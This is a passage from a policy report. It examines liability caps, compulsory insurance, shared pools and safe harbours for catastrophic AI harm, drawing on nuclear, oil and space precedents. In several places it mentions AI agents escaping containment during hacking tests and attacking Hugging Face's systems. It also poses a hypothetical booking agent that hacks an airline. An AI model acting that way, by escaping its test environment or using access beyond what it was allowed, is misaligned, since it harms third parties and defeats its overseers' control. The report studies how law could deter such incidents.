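| Oil, with the cap | 5.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 43.8 |
| Oil, without the cap | 20.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 28.8 |
| Space | 20.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.0 | 25.5 |

Unless Congress decides to help them, the victims bear more than half the loss under every set of rules. The developer pays least under the nuclear rules, because it owes only its own share of the pool and keeps almost all of its $20 billion. The victims bear least under the space rules, but only because the developer in this example is rich. If it had $1 billion, the victims would bear $44.5 billion under the space rules, while their loss under the nuclear rules would not change.

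The nuclear figures also overstate what a similar pool could raise for AI, because the nuclear pool has 95 contributors. If five frontier developers each paid $165.9 million, the pool would hold about $830 million. To match the nuclear pool, each would have to promise more than $3 billion.

### Versions for AI developers

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) copies the nuclear rules most directly. It proposes making developers of frontier models strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might define these by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure or the target, such as critical infrastructure. Only the developer would be liable, so a victim in a case like Meta's would not have to decide whether to blame Meta or its testing company. The developer's liability would also be limited,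 and it would have to insure against it.

Trout expects insurers to make the AI industry safer as well as pay claims. They would have to pool their money to offer enough cover, so they would not compete for customers and could demand inspections without losing business. He cites the nuclear industry's own safety institute. After one utility ignored its warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and regulator, which led to the dismissal of the chief executive and the chief operating officer.

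Nuclear insurers seem to take pricing seriously. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that they make a considerable effort to assess the risk at each site, but that policy limits protect them from catastrophic losses. An insurer that can lose at most $500 million has a reason to prevent accidents, but no financial reason to care whether one costs $1 billion or $100 billion.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) would deal with that problem by making the other frontier developers cover whatever a developer could not pay after a catastrophe, in proportion to the risk each one poses. In the $50 billion example, the developer would pay its $20 billion and its competitors would pay the remaining $30 billion. A competitor responsible for 40% of the others' combined risk would owe $12 billion. This liability would give companies good reason to share safety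 tools and check on each other.

Friedman suggests estimating risk from computing power, the number of model parameters and revenue from AI products. But these measure a company's size better than its care. A developer that built a much better sandbox would still owe the same share, unless the formula gave credit for it. With so few companies in the pool, one disaster could also bankrupt others that had done nothing wrong. Friedman would normally require the responsible developer to run out of money before the others paid, to discourage it from taking risks at their expense. He accepts that this might be unwise if the failing company was close to an important safety breakthrough, or if a less scrupulous rival might buy its assets.

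*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends a government backstop modeled on Price-Anderson. It cites figures from the AIUC report, which outlines about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. With a $20 billion pool, the government would cover up to $29.5 billion of a $50 billion loss. CSIS recommends preparing the scheme now but waiting for better data on AI incidents before setting it up. The law review article *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also uses Price-Anderson as its model.

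Some of the money could come from investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors earn interest on such a bond but lose some or all of their money if the disaster happens. These bonds would bring in more contributors than a pool of five developers could, though investors would want to know how likely a disaster is.

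### Reactors stay where they are

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls civil nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI, because a mistake in either could do more damage than any company could pay for. It concedes that the sources and likelihood of catastrophe are less clear for AI. Nobody has decades of records on how often frontier models fail, and a developer may replace its best model within months.

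Nuclear plants and offshore wells are also licensed, fairly few and fixed in one place, so a regulator can refuse to let an uninsured company operate. No federal agency licenses frontier models, and once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can collect a premium from everyone who runs a copy. Compulsory insurance would work better for the few developers that train the most capable models and keep them on their own machines.

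The harm from a reactor or rocket has physical limits. Engineers can estimate how far radiation will spread, and the Federal Aviation Administration can check who lives beneath a flight path. But the US Government Accountability Office has at times criticised the agency's method for estimating launch losses as outdated, according to *US Commercial Launches of Space Nuclear Systems* (2025). By contrast, an AI agent that reaches the internet could enter almost any connected system.

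The source of a nuclear accident is rarely in doubt, so victims know which company to claim against when the law makes one company exclusively liable. Hugging Face, by contrast, did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI got in touch. If an agent cannot be traced, exclusive liability gives its victims nothing. An industry fund could still pay them, as the oil fund does when nobody can find the source of a spill, but it would need a way to tell an escaped agent's attack from an ordinary hacker's.

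Even defining an "AI incident" would be difficult. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as one and over how much cover incidents of different severity should require. CSIS cites the case of Merck, a drug company hit by a cyberattack in 2017. Its insurers argued that the attack was an act of war, which the policies excluded, and the dispute over about $1.4 billion lasted until 2024. A statute on AI catastrophes would have to say who decides whether one has occurred.

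The comparison with space launches works best for planned tests of dangerous capabilities, because the developer knows when a test starts and which agents are in it, as a launch company knows when its rocket will leave. A regulator could set the insurance required for each test according to the agents' abilities and their possible routes to the internet. A test on an isolated network would then be cheaper to insure, which would reward developers for containing their agents.

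### What a cap buys

Supporters of Price-Anderson say the nuclear industry could not have started without its liability limits, and that victims get paid faster and more reliably than in an ordinary lawsuit. Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy, because the industry doesn't bear the full cost of the worst accidents. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in 2008 that the subsidy was worth less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new reactor. The figure is small because a very unlikely accident has a low expected cost, and it would be larger if accidents were more likely than the CBO assumed.

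Launch companies make a different argument for government cover, based on foreign competition. In 2004, the president of Sea Launch told Satellite News that the cover kept American companies on an equal footing with their rivals (*Launch Indemnification Extended Another Five Years*). Resources' *Space Launch Risk Redux* describes the same cover as taxpayers taking on part of the companies' liability. Both descriptions are accurate, and AI developers could make the same argument about competition with China.

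A cap on liability can also weaken the incentive to take care. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $50 billion accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The precaution is worth taking because it reduces expected harm by $25 million a year. But if the company would owe only $165.9 million after the accident, the precaution saves it about $83,000 a year in expected liability and saves its insurer at most $250,000 a year.

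Nuclear companies have a further reason to be careful, because a meltdown destroys an expensive reactor. Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island took about 14 years and cost around $1 billion. An AI developer still has its model after an agent escapes, so the same liability cap would leave it with less incentive to prevent accidents than a nuclear company has.

Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps what a company can pay. He would set the cap well above what developers could pay themselves and make them insure up to it. He suggests that raising it much beyond a level such as $200 billion would lead companies to scale back their work rather than take more care. This answers the objection if insurers will sell that much cover, but $200 billion is 400 times the largest policy American nuclear insurers write for a site. Trout would leave uninsurable risks to the government.

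The oil rules suggest a compromise in which a developer could keep its liability cap after an accident that careful work would not have prevented, but lose it after gross negligence or a breach of safety rules. That would give a company in OpenAI's position a strong reason to investigate warnings before it resumed testing. It would also make the developer's conduct the main issue in the largest cases. Victims who did not have to prove fault to recover up to the cap would have to prove something worse than ordinary carelessness to recover more.

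## Whether liability can deter harms too large to be paid for

Even if no statute caps a developer's liability, the developer cannot pay more than it has. Some scholars conclude that liability cannot be the main protection against catastrophes and that governments have to regulate AI developers directly. Weil thinks liability can still provide most of the protection if legislatures change its rules and require insurance.

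### The exchange in Lawfare

The two sides debated this in 2024 on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gave tort law a useful but secondary role. Courts can judge each accident on its facts even when regulators have fallen behind the technology, and companies find it harder to influence courts in fifty states than a single agency. The threat of damages also gives developers a reason to take precautions that no regulation requires. But most lawsuits settle before a ruling, so the law may take decades to become clear, and tort law is poorly suited to harms such as election interference. Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one.

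One of their objections applies even to a developer that could pay for any harm. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, but each estimates the danger differently. The company that underestimates it most will be the most eager to release its model, because it expects to pay the least in damages. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Liability doesn't deter a company that fails to see the danger, but a regulator can require precautions from all five.

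Weil replied that the basic problem with frontier AI is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. Economists usually recommend a tax for such problems. A carbon tax works because every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage and nobody can trace a particular storm to a particular power station. With AI, he argues, the risk added by each of a developer's decisions is hard to measure, but a harm is easier to trace to its source. He would therefore charge developers when the harm happens.

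Weil also doubts that regulators could write good enough rules. Rules are good at making companies adopt established safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. Strict liability gives developers a reason to look for precautions that nobody has invented yet. Weil also rejects nuclear-style caps on liability. A cap matters less for reactors because engineers know how to build them safely, but nobody can tell AI developers how to prevent the worst accidents, so he wants the developers to bear that risk.

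This is a strong argument against detailed technical rules, but a regulator could do a lot without knowing how to align a model. For example, it could forbid a company from resuming hacking tests after an escape until an outside expert agreed. In July, OpenAI's agents were back on the internet a day after the company resumed testing.

Neither side has moved far. Ramakrishnan wrote in 2026 that independent parties must have the legal power to check whether developers are investigating and reducing their risks before anyone is hurt. Weil still described liability as the central pillar of AI governance in a talk that February, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks on AI, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes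 on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*

Weil accepts regulation where liability cannot work. Suppose Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI then hurries to stay ahead and releases something harmful. No court would make Meta pay for the harm, so Weil thinks publishing powerful models may need direct regulation. He also favors government security rules to protect models from foreign intelligence services.

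### Shavell's conditions

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell proposed a general way to choose between liability and regulation. Liability works better when companies know more than regulators about the risks of their work. It also tends to cost less to run, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors have to check everyone. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm they might do, or might never be sued for it.

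Developers know far more than any government about their own models, which favours liability, but they may still not know enough. In early July, OpenAI's leaders did not understand what their agents' message board meant. A regulator that received incident reports from every developer might also notice a pattern that no single company could see.

Whether a developer can pay depends on how large the harm is. OpenAI could easily afford Hugging Face's cleanup costs, but no developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

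A developer might escape a lawsuit because nobody can trace the agent, because each victim has lost too little to sue, or because the victim prefers not to sue. Hugging Face, for example, chose not to. Evidence from medicine suggests that this is a serious weakness of liability. The Harvard Medical Practice Study compared about 30,000 records of patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984 with malpractice claims. Fewer than 2% of the patients injured by negligent care had filed a claim.

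The cost of inspections matters less for frontier AI than for most industries, because only a handful of developers would need inspecting. Under Shavell's conditions, liability suits harms of the size Hugging Face suffered, while regulation suits catastrophes. Shavell thought governments should often use both.

### A developer that cannot pay

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 0.1% risk of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the developer can lose at most the $1 trillion it has, so its expected liability is at most $1 billion. Spending $4 billion to halve the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but reduce the developer's expected liability by at most $500 million. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

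A company worth a trillion dollars may not be able to pay a trillion dollars in damages. NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* values Anthropic at about $1.4 trillion at the top of the price range for its share offering. Much of that value depends on future growth, and it would shrink quickly after a catastrophe. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, by the end of September the company had also committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. If Anthropic went bankrupt and broke those contracts, its suppliers would compete with its victims for its remaining assets.

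Liability might make a developer more reckless after an accident. Ramakrishnan describes a company that has caused a disaster and is waiting for a judgment that will probably bankrupt it. The company has little left to lose, so it may rush out a riskier model, hoping to earn enough to survive.

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence can deter such a company better than strict liability. In one of his examples, a developer can choose between three safety programmes, and a catastrophe would do $200 billion of damage. Assume that a court could take at most $32 billion from the developer, and that only the most expensive programme counts as reasonable care. The last three columns are in millions of dollars, and the developer's costs include the programme itself:

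| Safety programme | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Developer's expected cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | 2,000 | 330 | 330 |
| $50 million | 0.5% | 1,000 | 210 | 210 |
| $200 million | 0.1% | 200 | 232 | 200 |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the $50 million programme. Under negligence, it chooses the safest one, because taking reasonable care frees it from liability. Negligence has this advantage only if the most a court could take is between $30 billion and $37.5 billion. Below that range, neither rule would lead the developer to choose the safest programme, and above it, both would. The example also assumes that the jury knows which programme is reasonable. Weil would add that negligence does nothing to encourage the developer to devise a fourth programme.

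### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could make a developer pay for a risk in advance. An insurer that covered the whole $10 trillion in the earlier example would charge at least $10 billion. If the developer halved the risk by taking the $4 billion precaution, its premium could fall by about $5 billion, so the precaution would be worth buying.

Compulsory insurance makes companies more careful only if the insurer can tell how careful each one is. Shavell showed in a 2005 article that it can otherwise make them less careful, because a company pays the same premium whatever it does and no longer has its own money at stake.

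There is good evidence that such a requirement can work on a small scale. Oil companies in Texas could once avoid the cost of cleaning up their wells by going bankrupt. In the early 2000s the state began to require most of them to post bonds, typically $25,000 to $250,000 depending on how many wells they had. The economist Judson Boomhower found in a 2019 study that small companies then did much less environmental damage. Some left the business, and most of their production moved to larger companies with better records. But bond sellers could look at a company's finances and wells and learn from many earlier failures, while insurers have no such history for catastrophes caused by AI.

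In Weil's version, the required insurance cover would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy the model unless an insurer would sell it an affordable policy or investors would put up enough money instead. This would partly answer the worry about overconfident developers, because an outsider would have to agree that the risk was acceptable. But insurers can suffer from the winner's curse too. If several compete for a developer's business, the one that most underestimates the risk will offer the lowest price.

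A bigger problem is that insurers could not sell enough cover. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had a little over $700 billion of capital worldwide at the end of 2024, according to the insurance broker Aon. A law that required $10 trillion of cover would therefore amount to a ban. Requiring $10 billion would be practical, but it would leave 99.9% of a $10 trillion loss uninsured. Weil would deal with the rest through punitive damages for smaller accidents, but existing law mostly rules out such damages.

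Someone would also have to decide which capabilities are dangerous and how much insurance each requires, which is close to the technical judgment Weil doubts regulators can make well. He accepts that his plan is a hybrid of liability and regulation, so the two sides are closer than they may appear. They would still disagree over whether an official or an insurer should decide if a model is safe enough to deploy.

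### What insurers will cover now

Anthropic has told investors that it may not be able to get enough insurance. It published the registration statement for its share offering on 26 October 2026 and amended it in November. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in the October filing that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* (National Law Review) quotes the company as saying that it might be unable to insure some AI risks "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all".

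Companies list every risk they can think of in IPO filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning in Anthropic's filing is not an estimate of the danger. But Anthropic's insurance has already covered only part of one large loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

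Businesses that use AI may also lose insurance coverage for the harm it causes. Many older policies have no terms about AI, so they may cover harm from an AI agent by default, but insurers are now moving to exclude it. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Few policies contain these exclusions yet, but some of the exclusions are very broad. An exclusion for any claim "arising out of" an AI system's output could apply even if AI played only a minor part in the accident.

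Specialist policies fill some of the gaps, but they may not cover loss of control. Bloomberg Law describes some that cover only a listed model used for its declared purpose. If an agent deployed to book flights hacked into an airline's computers, the insurer could argue that this was not the declared purpose. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which could rule out almost any large language model.

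National Law Review compares AI insurance with the early market for cyberattack insurance. Insurers first covered cyberattacks unintentionally, then excluded them, and eventually sold separate policies. Cover for ordinary AI accidents may develop in the same way, since insurers learn from claims. They can learn much less about catastrophes, because these are too rare to produce many claims.

### Evidence from aircraft, implants and hospitals

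Nobody has measured whether liability prevents AI accidents, but economists have studied its effects in other industries. Small aircraft manufacturing is the usual example of an industry nearly destroyed by lawsuits, though liability was probably not the only reason for its decline. American manufacturers shipped 17,811 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994. Cessna stopped making small piston-engine planes in 1986 and blamed the cost of liability, but high fuel prices, tax changes and a large supply of used planes also hurt sales. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Cessna resumed production, but even with this protection the industry was still shipping fewer than 3,000 planes a year in 2000.

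The 1994 law also gave economists a way to test whether liability had made flying safer. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) found that accident rates fell by roughly 14% after planes reached the age at which their makers could no longer be sued. They concluded that owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. Letting customers sue may therefore make them less careful, and customers control much of the risk when they fly a plane or give an agent a task. The finding is less relevant to strangers such as Hugging Face, who can do little to make someone else's agents safer.

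Liability can also discourage suppliers. After a wave of lawsuits over jaw and breast implants around 1990, several large chemical companies stopped selling materials to implant makers because the sales earned them little and the lawsuits were expensive. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices and found that innovation in implants fell sharply. Similarly, a company that sells computing power or software tools to AI developers might withdraw from risky projects if victims could easily sue it too.

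The evidence from hospitals is mixed. Active-duty members of the US armed forces generally cannot sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, but their families can. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) used this difference, together with the closure of hospitals on some bases, to estimate how the threat of lawsuits affects treatment. When patients could not sue, spending on hospital care was about 5% lower, and patients did no worse by any measure the study used. But Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) studied five states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005, and found that hospitals there gradually became less safe than hospitals in comparable states without new caps.

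These studies make it hard to claim that more liability always reduces accidents, or that it never does. None of them concerns an accident that would bankrupt the defendant. Ball thinks liability alone does little to prevent catastrophes, because the possible costs are so extreme that managers tend to avoid thinking about them. He says in Hyperdimensional that empirical evidence supports this, but he does not name a study.

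### Secrecy, publicity and flight abroad

Ramakrishnan's worry that lawsuits discourage developers from looking for dangerous behaviour is especially serious for AI, because governments and researchers rely on developers to discover the risks. In a negligence case, a plaintiff could use a company's report about a dangerous test to prove that the company knew of the danger. The first plaintiff to sue OpenAI over the July attack built much of its complaint on the company's own reports, which supports Ramakrishnan's concern.

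*Catastrophic Liability* argues, to the contrary, that a developer that documents good practices can use the records to defend itself, because courts already ask whether a company's practices were reasonable and not merely common. This helps careful developers but does not reassure a company whose records would show that it ignored a warning.

Some hospitals have found that disclosing their mistakes benefits them. The University of Michigan's health system began admitting mistakes and offering compensation in the early 2000s. A 2010 study found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters. The study had no comparison group, and claims were also falling elsewhere in the state, so the policy may not account for the whole decline. Still, the study suggests that openness need not lead to more lawsuits.

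Legislatures could also allow extra damages when a developer fails to discover or disclose an accident that injured someone, as Ramakrishnan suggests. After a catastrophe, he would consider making directors and officers personally liable if they had not hired independent investigators beforehand. Executives cannot pay for a catastrophe either, but the fear of losing their own money might make them more careful than the fear of bankrupting the company.

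Lawsuits can also reveal information that companies would prefer to hide. Ramakrishnan cites studies in which damage to a company's reputation deterred misconduct more than the money it had to pay. Negligence suits have an advantage over strict liability here because the claimant has to find out what the company did wrong.

Another objection is that heavy liability would drive developers abroad. Moving would do little to protect a company that still sold its models to Americans, because American courts could usually hear their claims and seize the company's American assets. A foreign developer with no assets in the United States would be much harder to reach. Weil suggests a treaty under which the United States and China would enforce each other's tort judgments, though he admits this may not be feasible. Ordinary regulation has the same problem, since an American inspector has no authority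 in a Chinese laboratory.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. An AI developer might have to follow a published standard or pass an independent inspection. Some supporters hope this would encourage safety without exposing developers to unpredictable juries.

In Hyperdimensional, Ball proposes two ways to limit developers' liability. In the first, developers would accept a central regulator, either a government agency or a private body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, in exchange for immunity or firm limits on their liability. In the second, the industry or a standards body would define best practices, and companies that followed them would be protected. A company with a better idea could ignore the standard, but it would not have that protection if sued. This flexibility is useful while safety methods are changing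 quickly, but it also lets the most overconfident company ignore the standard.

Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a safe harbour can stop safety practices from improving, because a developer that has met the standard gains no further protection by exceeding it. This is a problem because no existing standard can guarantee that a frontier model is safe. They object more strongly to unconditional immunity, like the immunity websites have for their users' posts.

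Makers of medical devices already have strong protection of this kind. In *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court considered a catheter that had burst during a heart operation. It held that federal approval of the device barred the patient's claims under state law that its design and label were unsafe. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the federal rules. The protection is easier to justify for that catheter than it would be for AI, because the regulator had reviewed the particular device in detail before anyone could sell it.

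California has considered a private version of this approach. As introduced in 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such independent verification organisations, believes that tort law and AI are heading for conflict. Legislators later amended SB 813, so the original text doesn't show what protection, if any, developers now have in California.

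If developers could choose and pay private certifiers, a strict certifier might lose customers to a lenient one. The state could reduce this problem by withdrawing its approval from careless certifiers or by making them share liability for accidents they failed to foresee. A certificate for a released model should not protect a developer that switches off the model's safeguards for an internal test, because the certifier would have approved a different system.
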